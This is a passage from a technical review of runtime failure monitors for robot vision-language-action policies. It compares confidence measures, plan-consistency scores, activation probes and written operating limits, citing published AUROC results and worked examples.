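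Lee and Har avoid the extra training. They make four copies of a policy and add small random changes to some of the weights in each. All the copies start from the same noise, so any difference between the resulting chunks comes from the weights. The score is the variance of the actions across the four copies and the original, averaged over the chunk and then over the last five plans. The robot carries out only the original policy's actions.

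Engineers can also alter the input instead of the model. Zollo and Zemel reworded each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the model's confidence over the rewordings, while the robot followed the original instruction. This reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. Li and colleagues instead used disagreement between rewordings as a warning, with the weak early results described above.

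### When two different actions are both right

Variance is a poor measure of confidence when a task has more than one good solution. Suppose an obstacle stands in front of the inspection arm, and a monitor draws many chunks from the same observation. A confident policy plans to pass 8 cm to the left or 8 cm to the right, equally often, while an uncertain policy spreads its plans evenly from 10 cm left to 10 cm right. Some of the uncertain policy's plans would hit the obstacle, but their standard deviation is 5.8 cm, compared with 8 cm for the confident policy, so a monitor that used variance would raise its alarm for the confident policy.

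Entropy over binned positions gets the order right. If the program divides the 20 cm into five bins of 4 cm, the confident policy fills two of them and the confused policy fills all five:

$$H_{\text{confident}} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69, \qquad H_{\text{confused}} = \ln 5 \approx 1.61.$$

Entropy depends on how many bins the plans fill and not on how far apart the bins are.

In 2025, Römer and colleagues turned this into a score called *action-chunk entropy*. The program draws $B$ chunks from the same observation. For each future step $i$, it bins the planned gripper positions one dimension at a time, estimates their entropy $\hat{E}$, and adds up the results over the $H$ steps of the chunk:

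$$s_{\text{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat{E}\big(a_{t+i}^{(1)}, \dots, a_{t+i}^{(B)}\big).$$

Binning whole chunks at once would not work, because five bins for each of three coordinates over 16 steps would give $5^{48}$ combinations, too many for any practical number of samples to fill.

Action-chunk entropy still increases with the number of good options. In one of Römer and colleagues' tasks, the robot stacks three blocks, which it can do in six different orders. If all six plans were equally likely and fell in separate bins, the entropy would be $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, higher than the confused policy's in the example. The threshold therefore has to be based on successful rollouts that include such choices.

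Token probabilities have the same problem. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give the example of an empty gripper on a moving arm. Whether it is open or closed makes no difference, and the people who recorded the demonstrations may have opened and closed it at random. A policy that copied the demonstrations perfectly would give "open" and "close" a probability of 0.5 each and still succeed every time.

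### How well raw confidence predicts failure

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors based on raw confidence detected failures about as well as chance, the result that most limits its use. The team ran OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks for a simulated arm, where it succeeded in 51% of rollouts. The monitors used the average and maximum of token entropy and negative log-likelihood, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 15 to 25% of successful rollouts. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They did no better on the tasks used to develop them than on new ones.

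Action-chunk entropy reached about 0.60 on the same rollouts, using ten sampled actions per step. The results probably differ because token entropy ignores the distance between actions. It has the same value whether the model splits its probability between two neighbouring tokens, which move the gripper to almost the same place, or between two tokens that move it in opposite directions. Binning the sampled positions groups neighbouring tokens together.

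Francis-Meretzki and colleagues first confirmed the poor result on the same model and tasks. Five simple summaries of the token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.56. Their Brier scores were 0.27 to 0.40, worse than the 0.25 that results from always reporting 0.5.

The researchers then fed the sequence of token probabilities into a small recurrent network trained on rollouts labelled as successes or failures. The AUROC rose to 0.74 on the training tasks and 0.73 on new ones. They used the scores only up to the length of the shortest rollout of each task, so failures were not easier to detect just because they ran longer.

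The token probabilities therefore contained information about failure, but taking their average or maximum lost it. A network can learn that uncertainty about the gripper matters during a grasp but is harmless in free movement. Unlike the average and maximum, the network needs labelled failures to learn from.

The paper's own contribution is the way it trains the network. The ordinary method compares the prediction at every step with the final outcome. *Temporal-difference* training compares each prediction $f(h_t)$, based on the history $h_t$ up to that step, with the next prediction, and only the last one with the outcome $y$:

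$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t<T} \big(f(h_t) - f(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T) - y\big)^2.$$

A rollout can go well for a long time before it fails. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, ordinary training did nearly as well as temporal-difference training, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.73, so most of the improvement came from the labels. Temporal-difference training helped more on a real WidowX arm, where it cut the Brier score on new tasks from 0.34 to 0.19 and raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.73.

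The trained network was less successful on a real Franka arm with a different model, $\pi_0$-FAST, where its AUROC was 0.64 on the training tasks and only 0.57 on new ones. With the same model in simulation, the AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.83 respectively. The untrained maximum probability also had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63 in simulation, so raw confidence can be more informative than it was for OpenVLA.

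Policies without tokens gave better results, although differences between the tests make them hard to compare. Lee and Har tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a flow-matching VLA, on 6,000 simulated rollouts with changes to the objects' position or appearance, or to the surroundings. The table lists their results with the others, but balanced accuracy and AUROC are not interchangeable.

| Study | Policy | Signal | Result |
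|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | OpenVLA | Token entropy and likelihood | Balanced accuracy 0.49–0.53 |
| Park and colleagues | OpenVLA | Action-chunk entropy | Balanced accuracy 0.60–0.61 |
| Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | OpenVLA | Simple summaries of token probabilities | AUROC 0.47–0.56 |
| Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | OpenVLA | Token probabilities with a trained network | AUROC 0.73–0.74 |
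| Lee and Har | $\pi_{0.5}$ | Variance of sampled actions | AUROC 0.81 |
| Lee and Har | $\pi_{0.5}$ | Action-chunk entropy | AUROC 0.84 |
| Lee and Har | $\pi_{0.5}$ | Disagreement after small weight changes | AUROC 0.87 |
| Römer and colleagues (2026) | Several flow-matching policies | Disagreement between two copies | Balanced accuracy 0.72 |

Part of the gap arises because the two models failed under different conditions. OpenVLA failed about half the time on ordinary tasks, whereas $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in about 95% of ordinary LIBERO-10 rollouts and failed mostly after the researchers had changed the scene. Disagreement between versions of a model should increase in scenes that the training data did not cover, so Lee and Har's test suits that measure.

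Another part probably comes from the length confound, because Lee and Har score each rollout by its highest value from start to finish. This could inflate all the AUROCs in their study, though it matters less for comparing signals.

The ranking of the signals is also less clear than it appears from the averages. Disagreement after weight changes beat the variance of sampled actions in all 12 groups of tests, but it beat action-chunk entropy in only six. Its average is higher than that of action-chunk entropy mainly because of groups in which action-chunk entropy did badly.

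Lee and Har tested the signals on a real arm that had learned to pick up a green cup but was given a black one. Over 50 rollouts, disagreement after weight changes had an AUROC of 0.86, and action-chunk entropy had 0.72. Random network distillation, which measures only how unfamiliar the input is, did best at 0.95. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be more closely linked to failure when a robot has only one task.

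The size of the weight changes needed adjusting too. The best setting was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real arm, where a setting of 0.3 reduced the AUROC to 0.40. The method is training-free, as Lee and Har say, but they used ten failed rollouts to help choose the real-robot setting, so an owner without any recorded failures would have to guess it.

Römer and colleagues' disagreement score needs no examples of failure to set its alarm threshold. In their comparison, it raised no alarm in 81% of successful rollouts, compared with 58% and 54% for two monitors that detect unfamiliar input. Its balanced accuracy of 0.72 was eight percentage points higher than the next-best method's, but a monitor with that accuracy still makes many mistakes.

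### Confident error

A model can be highly confident and wrong because its confidence only measures how one answer scores against the others available to it. The defect classifier has to divide its probability between "cracked" and "sound", even for an image of an empty belt. With the softmax function, confidence also rises as the gap between the scores widens, whether or not the training data included anything like the image. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. If a strange reflection widens the gap to 6, the confidence rises to 0.998.

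Distortion can also remove evidence that would have lowered the model's confidence. If haze on the lens hides a hairline crack, the housing looks sound in the image, and the classifier may be more confident than it would be with a clean lens. No measure calculated from that image alone can reveal the crack.

Deliberate manipulation is worse because an attacker can optimise for high confidence directly. Someone with access to the classifier can calculate which small pixel changes most increase the score for "sound", apply them, and repeat until the classifier gives a cracked housing a 0.99 probability of being sound. A threshold on low confidence would not detect this attack.

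A policy that controls movement can make the same kind of error by following a memorised pattern. In one of Lee and Har's tests, the robot grasped a bowl correctly and then put it where the plate had been during training, although the plate was now elsewhere. The disagreement score crossed its threshold before the robot failed.

Disagreement between copies of the model with altered weights did less well in a group of tests with moved objects, where the robot succeeded only 21% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.64, probably because the altered copies shared much of the same error. The variance of sampled actions had an AUROC of 0.48 and action-chunk entropy 0.43, both no better than chance. If every sampled plan heads for the same wrong place, the plans agree closely and the model appears confident.

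Confidence can also stay high after a failure has become irreversible. Zollo and Zemel tracked OpenVLA's confidence through 500 rollouts on each of several sets of tasks. Average confidence during successful and failed rollouts differed most about halfway through, and the gap closed again towards the end. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may be unable to complete its task, but the model can still assign a high probability to its next action if that action is obvious, such as withdrawing the gripper.

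The halfway point of a rollout is unknown until the rollout ends. It also comes later in failures, which run until the timeout, so some of the difference in the middle may reflect elapsed time. A working monitor would need another way to estimate how far the task had progressed.

### What the average can reveal

Individual confidence values vary so much that a small shift is invisible in any one of them. Suppose the defect classifier's confidence normally averages 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and haze on the lens lowers the average to 0.91. A single value of 0.91 means nothing. But the arm handles 600 housings an hour, and if the values are independent, the hourly average has a standard error of

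$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{600}} \approx 0.004.$$

The drop of 0.02 is then about five standard errors. CUSUM could detect it within the hour. The shift is 0.2 standard deviations, so if one false alarm a day (one per 14,400 housings) is allowed, the approximate formula for CUSUM's delay gives $\ln(14{,}400)/0.02$, or about 480 housings, which take 48 minutes. Real housings come in batches that resemble each other, so a safe threshold would have to be higher and the alarm would come later.

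If the classifier is calibrated, its average confidence is also an estimate of its accuracy, so an average of 0.93 means about 7% of its labels are wrong, and 0.91 means about 9%. But calibration often deteriorates when conditions change, as Zollo and Zemel note, so the drop is more reliable as a sign that something has changed than as an estimate of how many more housings the arm is sorting wrongly.

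A change in the mix of parts can produce the same drop. If the model's average confidence on a new type of housing is 0.85 and that housing makes up a quarter of the parts, the overall average falls from 0.93 to 0.91, even though confidence on the old parts hasn't changed. Engineers can check for this by keeping a separate average for each type of part.

Engineers with a fleet can also compare robots. If twenty arms run the same model and average confidence falls on only one of them, the cause is probably local, such as its lens or lighting. If it falls on all twenty in the same hour, a software update or a new batch of parts is more likely. An update can also change the scale of the confidence values without changing any decisions, so engineers need a new baseline after each one.

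The monitor should react to a rise in average confidence as well as a fall, because haze that hides cracks could raise confidence while reducing the number of reported defects.

Research on robot policies offers some indirect support for using averages. In 2026, Römer and colleagues averaged uncertainty over the opening scenes of each of ten long simulated tasks and used rank correlation to compare it with the success rate on that task. Here, a correlation of 1 means that ranking the tasks from most to least uncertain also ranks them from least to most successful, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. For one model, SmolVLA, the correlation was 0.71 for disagreement between two copies of the model, 0.31 for action-chunk entropy and 0.10 for token entropy. For two other models, the correlation for disagreement was 0.53 and 0.44.

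They also gave SmolVLA five increasingly distorted versions of each instruction. Of the measures they tried, disagreement between the copies followed the decline in success most consistently. This test is closer to a gradual change on a working robot, but they ran it in simulation and did not measure how soon an average would give warning.

Averaging a confidence measure reduces random variation but can't add information the measure lacks. Token entropy did poorly in Park and colleagues' test on single rollouts, and again when Römer and colleagues averaged it over whole tasks with a different model. Before tracking a fleet's average confidence, an owner should check on recorded rollouts that the chosen measure differs between conditions where the robot does well and conditions where it does badly.

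## Unstable plans and warning signs inside the model

A policy can have high confidence in each plan and still keep switching between very different ones. If the inspection arm plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, the chunks sampled at any one moment may still all agree, so a confidence measure would look normal while the arm swings from side to side. Comparing successive chunks over the time steps they share would reveal the changes.

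### Comparing plans for the same steps

Subtracting one chunk from the next can mislead when a task has several good solutions. If going left and going right are equally good, two chunks drawn from the same distribution will differ in direction half the time. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, therefore compare whole batches of chunks. Each time the policy plans, a program draws a new batch and calculates its statistical distance from the previous one over the steps where they overlap. They call this measure STAC.

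One of the distances they use is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are plans from the earlier batch, $y$ and $y'$ are plans from the new one, and the bars are averages over pairs. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones. If all the plans on one side of the obstacle are nearly identical, the results are:

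| Earlier batch | New batch | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

A choice that stays open does not raise the score, and a reversal raises it four times as much as settling on one side.

STAC raises an alarm when the running total of these distances crosses its threshold. In simulated box-closing with familiar and unfamiliar boxes, it detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successes. A monitor based on the variance of the policy's output detected only 26% of failures. STAC's alarms came on average about 7 seconds into failed rollouts with familiar boxes and 15 seconds into those with unfamiliar boxes.

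These figures may partly reflect rollout length, because the total can only rise and a failed rollout may continue after a successful one would have ended.

STAC also misses failures in which the plans stay steady, such as when a robot stalls. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, it caught only 44%. Agia and colleagues therefore combined it with a vision-language model that receives a video of the rollout so far and assesses whether the robot is making progress. The combined system, Sentinel, caught 93% but raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points. The vision-language model averaged 14 seconds per response, which may be acceptable for a stalled robot but is too slow for one about to hit something.

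### ActProbe's two quantities

Drawing a batch of chunks every time the policy plans is slow for a large model. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures of VLAs, found that drawing ten chunks instead of one made planning take 1.5 times as long with the model $\pi_0$ and 2.2 times as long with $\pi_0$-FAST.

Huang and colleagues avoid this cost in ActProbe, which uses only the chunks that the policy generates anyway. Write $a_{k|t}$ for the action that the policy planned at step $t$ for step $k$, and $D$ for the number of dimensions in an action. As before, $H$ is the length of a chunk and $h$ is the execution horizon. The first quantity, the *temporal consistency error* (TCE), is the mean squared difference over the overlap:

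$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-h)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-h-1} \lVert a_{t+i|t-h} - a_{t+i|t} \rVert^2 .$$

The second, the *action chunk magnitude* (ACM), is the size of the current chunk:

$$\text{ACM}_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \lVert a_{t+i|t} \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose two chunks overlap for two steps, and the earlier one moves the arm 1.0 cm and then 1.2 cm to the left. If the new chunk moves it 1.1 cm and then 1.0 cm to the left, the TCE is 0.025. If the new chunk moves it 1.0 cm and then 1.2 cm to the right, the TCE is 4.88.

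The ACM can't detect this reversal, because it measures the size of a movement and not its direction. But it can detect a policy that consistently plans oversized movements, which the TCE would miss. Huang and colleagues include the ACM because they expect oversized corrections to precede many failures.

OpenVLA plans one action at a time, so its plans don't overlap. For this model, the TCE is the squared difference between successive actions, which measures how jerky the movement is rather than how often the plan changes.

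A small recurrent network turns the two quantities into a probability of failure. It also receives the fraction of the allowed time that has passed, and starts from a numerical summary of the instruction. The whole calculation takes about three milliseconds per chunk. The network learns from rollouts labelled as successes or failures, so an owner needs recorded failures to train it.

ActProbe's performance depends heavily on the instruction it receives. For coffee-making tasks in simulation, replacing the instruction's summary with one from an unrelated kind of task cut its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.40. Without any instruction, the AUROC was 0.63. In a factory, the monitor could therefore perform worse with the wrong instruction than with none.

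ActProbe's comparison of single chunks conflicts with the reasoning behind STAC. Agia and colleagues found that a simple distance between plans did poorly in a task with several good solutions. But when Huang and colleagues resampled chunks from $\pi_{0.5}$ on household tasks and scored them without a trained network, a simple distance did better than maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). On new tasks, the mean squared difference had an AUROC of 0.68, while MMD had 0.52.

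The number of samples may explain part of this. According to *SAFE*, the original STAC used 256 sampled chunks, which is impractical with a large VLA. With ten samples, STAC's AUROC on new tasks was 0.48 for $\pi_0$, compared with 0.69 for a version that used one chunk per planning step. With $\pi_0$-FAST, however, ten samples did slightly better than one (0.85 vs. 0.81). An owner would have to try both on recorded rollouts of the robot's own policy.

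### Probes on internal activations

Warning signs may appear inside the policy before it outputs a plan. *Activations* are the numbers that a network's layers compute between input and output, and a *probe* is a small model trained to estimate something from them. Probes require access to the policy's internals, whereas ActProbe requires only the actions.

*SAFE* trains probes on activations from the last layer of a VLA. The simpler version, SAFE-MLP, scores each step separately and adds up the results:

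$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_i)\big).$$

Here $e_i$ is the list of activations at step $i$, $g$ is a small network, and $\sigma$ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. A second version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps.

The idea came from a two-dimensional map of $\pi_0$-FAST's activations. On simulated tasks, activations from failing rollouts gathered in one region, even across different tasks. These failures also looked alike, since the actions became unstable and the arm often moved out of the camera's view. OpenVLA's failures formed small, more scattered clusters, because the robot usually froze or shook in one position.

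SAFE-MLP's score can only rise during a rollout, so longer rollouts would tend to score higher in an ordinary comparison. *SAFE* removes this effect in simulation by cutting every rollout of a LIBERO-10 task to the length of the shortest one for that task. In its other tests, successes and failures of the same task ran equally long.

With this control, SAFE-MLP had an average AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks and SAFE-LSTM had 0.77, over four combinations of model and simulator. The best competing method had 0.74. It compared each new list of activations with its nearest neighbours among stored successes and failures, and needed no trained network. A very simple method could therefore get most of the useful information, once it had examples of failure. The LIBERO-10 tests used 50 rollouts for each of ten tasks, three of which the researchers kept out of training.

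Setting the alarm threshold was harder. The researchers calibrated it on successful rollouts of familiar tasks, then tested it on new tasks. The false-alarm rate exceeded the nominal rate in three of five sets of tests.

### Actions or activations

Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with both versions of SAFE on tasks that none of the monitors had trained on. Besides LIBERO-10, they used a set of simulated household tasks called RoboCasa and another VLA called GR00T. The table gives the AUROC over the first quarter of each rollout. The last row is the single-chunk version of STAC, which has no trained network.

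| Monitor | $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, RoboCasa | $\pi_{0.5}$, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 0.714 | 0.738 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.589 | 0.679 | 0.615 | 0.710 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.592 | 0.559 | 0.613 | 0.731 |
| Single-chunk STAC | 0.652 | – | 0.738 | 0.660 |

ActProbe did best in every column, but its lead over the next-best monitor ranged from six percentage points to less than one. Its large leads over SAFE-MLP with $\pi_0$ and GR00T seem less impressive because the untrained comparison of plans also beat SAFE-MLP in both tests. Each LIBERO-10 test had three new tasks and each RoboCasa test had seven, with up to 50 rollouts per task. The results are averages over three random seeds.

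Activations were more competitive on familiar tasks, where SAFE-MLP had an AUROC of 0.809 with OpenVLA, compared with 0.763 for ActProbe. Huang and colleagues suggest that activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a probe can learn patterns specific to the tasks it has seen. That may be an advantage for an arm that does the same job every day.

ActProbe's result may also partly reflect the time signal in its input, because the first quarter of a long, failed rollout ends later than the first quarter of a short, successful one. Huang and colleagues do not describe a test on rollouts of equal length. An earlier version of their experiment, using whole rollouts, gave an AUROC of 0.99 for OpenVLA on new tasks, about what a timer alone would achieve.

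### Finding the onset from a single label

SAFE and ActProbe label every step of a failed rollout as a failure, although the robot may have worked normally for most of it. If the inspection arm picks up a housing correctly and then drops it at the tray, they label the correct grasp as a failure too. Labelling each step by hand would fix this but takes too long.

Park and colleagues developed Hide-and-Seek to find the bad steps from one label per rollout. A recurrent network reads the policy's activations and gives each step a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1. Training has two objectives. The first compares a failed rollout with a successful one and requires the highest score in the failure to exceed the highest score in the success by a margin $m_r$:

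$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\Big(0,\; m_r - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Big).$$

The network only has to score one step in the failed rollout as worse than every step in the successful one, so it can still give the good grasp a low score.

The second objective divides the failed rollout at its estimated onset $\hat t$, the step at which the score rises most. It requires the average score from that step onwards to exceed the average before it by a margin $m_o$:

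$$\hat t = \arg\max_t\,(s_t - s_{t-1}), \qquad L_{\text{intra}} = \max\Big(0,\; m_o - \bar s_{t \ge \hat t} + \bar s_{t < \hat t}\Big).$$

Suppose the scores in a failed rollout are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The largest rise is from 0.2 to 0.7, so the estimated onset is the fourth step. The average score is 0.13 before that step and 0.77 from then on, so the gap exceeds a margin of 0.5.

The second objective is circular because it uses the network's own scores to locate the onset. Park and colleagues therefore train with the first objective alone for 50 of the 300 passes through the data. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, most of the benefit came from the first objective, which compares the highest scores. It gave a balanced accuracy of 0.83 alone, compared with 0.58 for the second objective alone and 0.84 for both together.

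To check the estimated onset times, the researchers had the language model GPT-5.2 mark when each failure began in the recorded videos. The marked onsets came, on average, 40% of the way through the rollout for OpenVLA and 48% for $\pi_0$, compared with estimated averages of 42% and 47%. The agreement is encouraging, but the averages could match even if many individual estimates were wrong, because early and late errors could cancel out.

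Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the marked onset by an average of 2 to 8% of the rollout's length. With OpenVLA on new tasks, SAFE-MLP's alarms came 27% of the rollout's length after it. If a failed rollout of the inspection arm lasted 12 seconds, Hide-and-Seek's alarm would come between a quarter of a second and one second before the onset. These averages leave out missed failures, and early and late alarms can cancel out here too. The thresholds allowed false alarms in 15 to 25% of successful rollouts, so some of the early alarms may have come before a failure by chance.

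On new LIBERO-10 tasks, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy was 0.83 with OpenVLA and 0.89 with $\pi_0$, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for SAFE-MLP. The tests used 500 rollouts per policy and counted an alarm at any step, which gives longer rollouts an advantage.

### Why a high AUROC can come with frequent warnings

A test by Mahato and Ren shows that an excellent AUROC can mean little to someone who has to respond to the alarms. They ran OpenVLA 20 times on each of five LIBERO-10 tasks, then repeated the runs with a black rectangle covering part of the camera image. Successes fell from 57 in 100 to 17 in 100. They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

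A rule placed the moment of failure at the first wrong grasp, drop or lack of progress, or at the timeout if none of these occurred. Within failed rollouts, the probe identified the last 15 steps before that moment with an AUROC of 0.972. A score based on how much small changes to the image altered the actions had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

Mahato and Ren's test was unusually easy because it used rollouts with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as those used for training, so the probe may have been matching situations from its training data. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, without retraining the probe, the AUROC fell to 0.689. A third disturbance, a change of colour, caused no failures in 100 rollouts, so it could not be used to test failure detection.

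Comparing steps only within failed rollouts removes the difference in length between successes and failures, but the steps before a failure come late in the rollout, so a probe could do well by estimating how much time has passed. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their probe may respond to progress through the task or to poor image quality.

The alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of scores from rollouts with unaltered images. On those rollouts, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout, although a warning was active in only 2.63% of steps. In a 400-step rollout, that would be about ten steps of warning, in three or four short bursts.

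These figures are compatible with a high AUROC because AUROC compares one bad step with one normal step, while a working monitor has to judge hundreds of normal steps for every few bad ones. Suppose a failed rollout has 500 steps, of which 15 come just before the failure, and the scores of bad and normal steps follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.972, a threshold that 5% of normal steps exceed would catch about 85% of the bad ones. The result would be

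$$0.85 \times 15 \approx 13 \text{ correct warnings}, \qquad 0.05 \times 485 \approx 24 \text{ false ones}.$$

Nearly two thirds of the flagged steps would be false alarms, even in a rollout that was about to fail. A successful rollout of the same length would have 25 false alarms.

This problem shows up in the probe's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. Averaged over all thresholds, precision was 0.352 with the covered image and only 0.062 with the shifted one.

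Some of the warnings on unaltered images may have been correct, because OpenVLA often failed with those images too. The average does not show how the warnings were split between successes and failures.

The problem arises partly because the threshold limits false warnings per step rather than per rollout. Engineers could instead calibrate it on the highest score in each successful rollout, as ActProbe does, or require several high scores in a row. Either change would reduce the short bursts, but it would also delay alarms and leave some failures undetected.

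### Results on real robots

Most of the evidence for these monitors comes from simulation, and results on real hardware vary widely. The largest hardware test with a known sample size is in *SAFE*, which used a Franka arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. All 780 rollouts ran for a time fixed by the task, so length could not separate successes from failures. On new tasks, no monitor had an AUROC above 0.64. The researchers think the failures, unlike those in simulation, were too varied to share a recognisable pattern.

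ActProbe did worse when Huang and colleagues moved it from simulation to a humanoid robot without retraining it or resetting the threshold. It correctly classified 11 of 24 recorded attempts to pick up a pear or a milk carton, compared with five for SAFE-MLP and one for the single-chunk version of STAC. Random guessing would get 12 right on average. A monitor trained in simulation therefore needs at least a new threshold before anyone relies on it.

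Results were better when researchers calibrated or trained the monitor on the same robot. Agia and colleagues set STAC's threshold using ten successful rollouts of a mobile robot pushing a chair, then tested it on ten successes and ten failures. It caught eight of the failures, on average 9.8 seconds into the rollout, and raised one false alarm. The vision-language model caught nine with no false alarms, but took 12.9 seconds. Together they caught all ten after 9.6 seconds, with one false alarm. With only ten failures, catching eight is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

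Park and colleagues trained Hide-and-Seek on rollouts from a real xArm 6 running $\pi_{0.5}$. On new tasks, its balanced accuracy was 0.91 for handling cubes and 0.97 for kitchen tasks, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for SAFE-MLP. Hide-and-Seek's scores are far better than the AUROC of 0.64 in *SAFE*, but the robots, policies and tasks differed, so the method may not account for all of the improvement.

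We can learn little from these results about how much time an alarm leaves to respond. Agia and colleagues count detection times from the start of the rollout, so the times do not show how long the robot had been failing before the alarm. In two Franka arm examples in *SAFE*, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

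## Approaching and crossing written operating limits

Engineers choose a written limit before the robot starts work, so setting it doesn't require recorded rollouts, unlike setting thresholds for monitors that use a policy's plans or activations. If the inspection arm's speed limit is 0.5 m/s and a sensor measures 0.6 m/s, the arm has exceeded the limit regardless of what its policy computed.

### Limits on the robot and on its surroundings

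Some written limits apply to the robot, such as its top speed, gripping force, joint angles, motor temperature and the zone it may enter. Others apply to its surroundings and make up most of the operational design domain (ODD).

The term ODD comes from self-driving cars. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, reproduces the definition in SAE J3016, a driving automation standard. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed a driving system or one of its features. These conditions can include weather, place, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic.

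ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to write an ODD for a road vehicle. It distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain* (the conditions where the vehicle will work) and the *current operational domain* (the conditions around it now). Suppose the inspection arm's ODD requires between 300 and 1,000 lux of light over the belt, but sunlight through the factory's roof reaches 3,000 lux on summer afternoons. The engineers could have predicted this from the target domain. A light meter measures the current domain and shows when the arm is outside its ODD.

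Because no ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet, the standard calls for objective boundaries and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle leaves its ODD. It does not cover how to monitor the ODD's conditions, but under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state.

ISO 10218:2025 is the current safety standard for industrial robots. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the new edition sorts robots into two classes, specifies a test for the maximum force of each arm and adds cybersecurity requirements. IDEC, a company that sells safety components, says the class depends on the arm's mass, maximum force and maximum speed. A software update that raised the top speed could therefore move a robot into a class with stricter requirements.

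### Clear but late

A crossed limit is the clearest signal a monitor can give, because anyone with an accurate measurement can confirm it without knowing how the robot normally behaves. It is often also the last signal to appear. An arm whose aim drifts by a millimetre a day may deviate for weeks before it enters a forbidden zone, so an alarm triggered by that entry gives no advance warning.

Conditions around a robot can cross a written limit before the robot makes any mistakes. For example, if the light over the belt falls below 300 lux, the alarm may go off before the arm missorts any housings.

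For limits on the robot, a monitor can give earlier warning by measuring the *margin*, the difference between the current value and the limit.

### Time to violation

The simplest way to estimate when a robot will reach a limit is to divide the remaining margin by the rate at which it is shrinking. A motor at 70 °C that warms by half a degree a minute will reach a limit of 80 °C in 20 minutes, which leaves plenty of time to act.

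A moving arm also needs time to stop. Suppose the arm moves at $v = 0.5$ m/s towards a forbidden zone $d = 0.4$ m away. Its controller takes $t_r = 0.1$ s to react, and its brakes slow it by $b = 1$ m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175 \text{ m}.$$

The arm would reach the zone in 0.8 s, but the last safe moment to brake comes sooner:

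$$\frac{d - d_{\text{stop}}}{v} = \frac{0.4 - 0.175}{0.5} = 0.45 \text{ s}.$$

Speed matters more than distance here. At 1 m/s, the arm would need 0.6 m to stop, so it could not stop in time with only 0.4 m left.

The calculation assumes that the arm keeps its current speed and direction. If the policy outputs action chunks, a program can check the planned movement instead. *Shield-Loco* (2026) does this for legged robots. It simulates the planned footholds several steps ahead and looks for alternatives only if the simulation predicts a violation.

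### How far a movement was from breaking a rule

Some rules depend on time. A gripper might be allowed to exceed 20 newtons, but never for more than half a second. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for writing such rules. A movement's *robustness value* for a rule is positive if the movement obeyed the rule and negative if it broke the rule, and the size of the value shows the margin.

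For the rule "always stay at least 10 cm from the zone", the robustness is the smallest margin during the movement:

$$\rho = \min_t \big(d(t) - 0.10\big).$$

If the arm's distances are 0.40, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.18 m, the robustness is 0.02 m. A pass-or-fail check would accept this movement, but the robustness value shows that the arm came within 2 cm of breaking the rule.

A rule that something must happen within a certain time uses a maximum instead. The rule for the gripper combines both:

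$$\rho = \min_t \; \max_{s \in [t,\, t+0.5]} \big(20 - F(s)\big).$$

If the force $F$ is normally 18 newtons and jumps to 26 for a fifth of a second, every half-second window still contains a moment at 18, so the robustness is +2. A plain limit of 20 newtons would raise an alarm.

A program can combine several rules by taking the lowest robustness value, but it must first put the values on a common scale, because comparing 2 cm with 2 newtons is meaningless. The result also depends on a single worst moment, so one bad reading can distort it.

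### How fast the margin may shrink

A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ measures the margin in state $x$. It is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The robot must satisfy

$$\dot h + \gamma h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\gamma$ is a constant that the engineers choose. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach.

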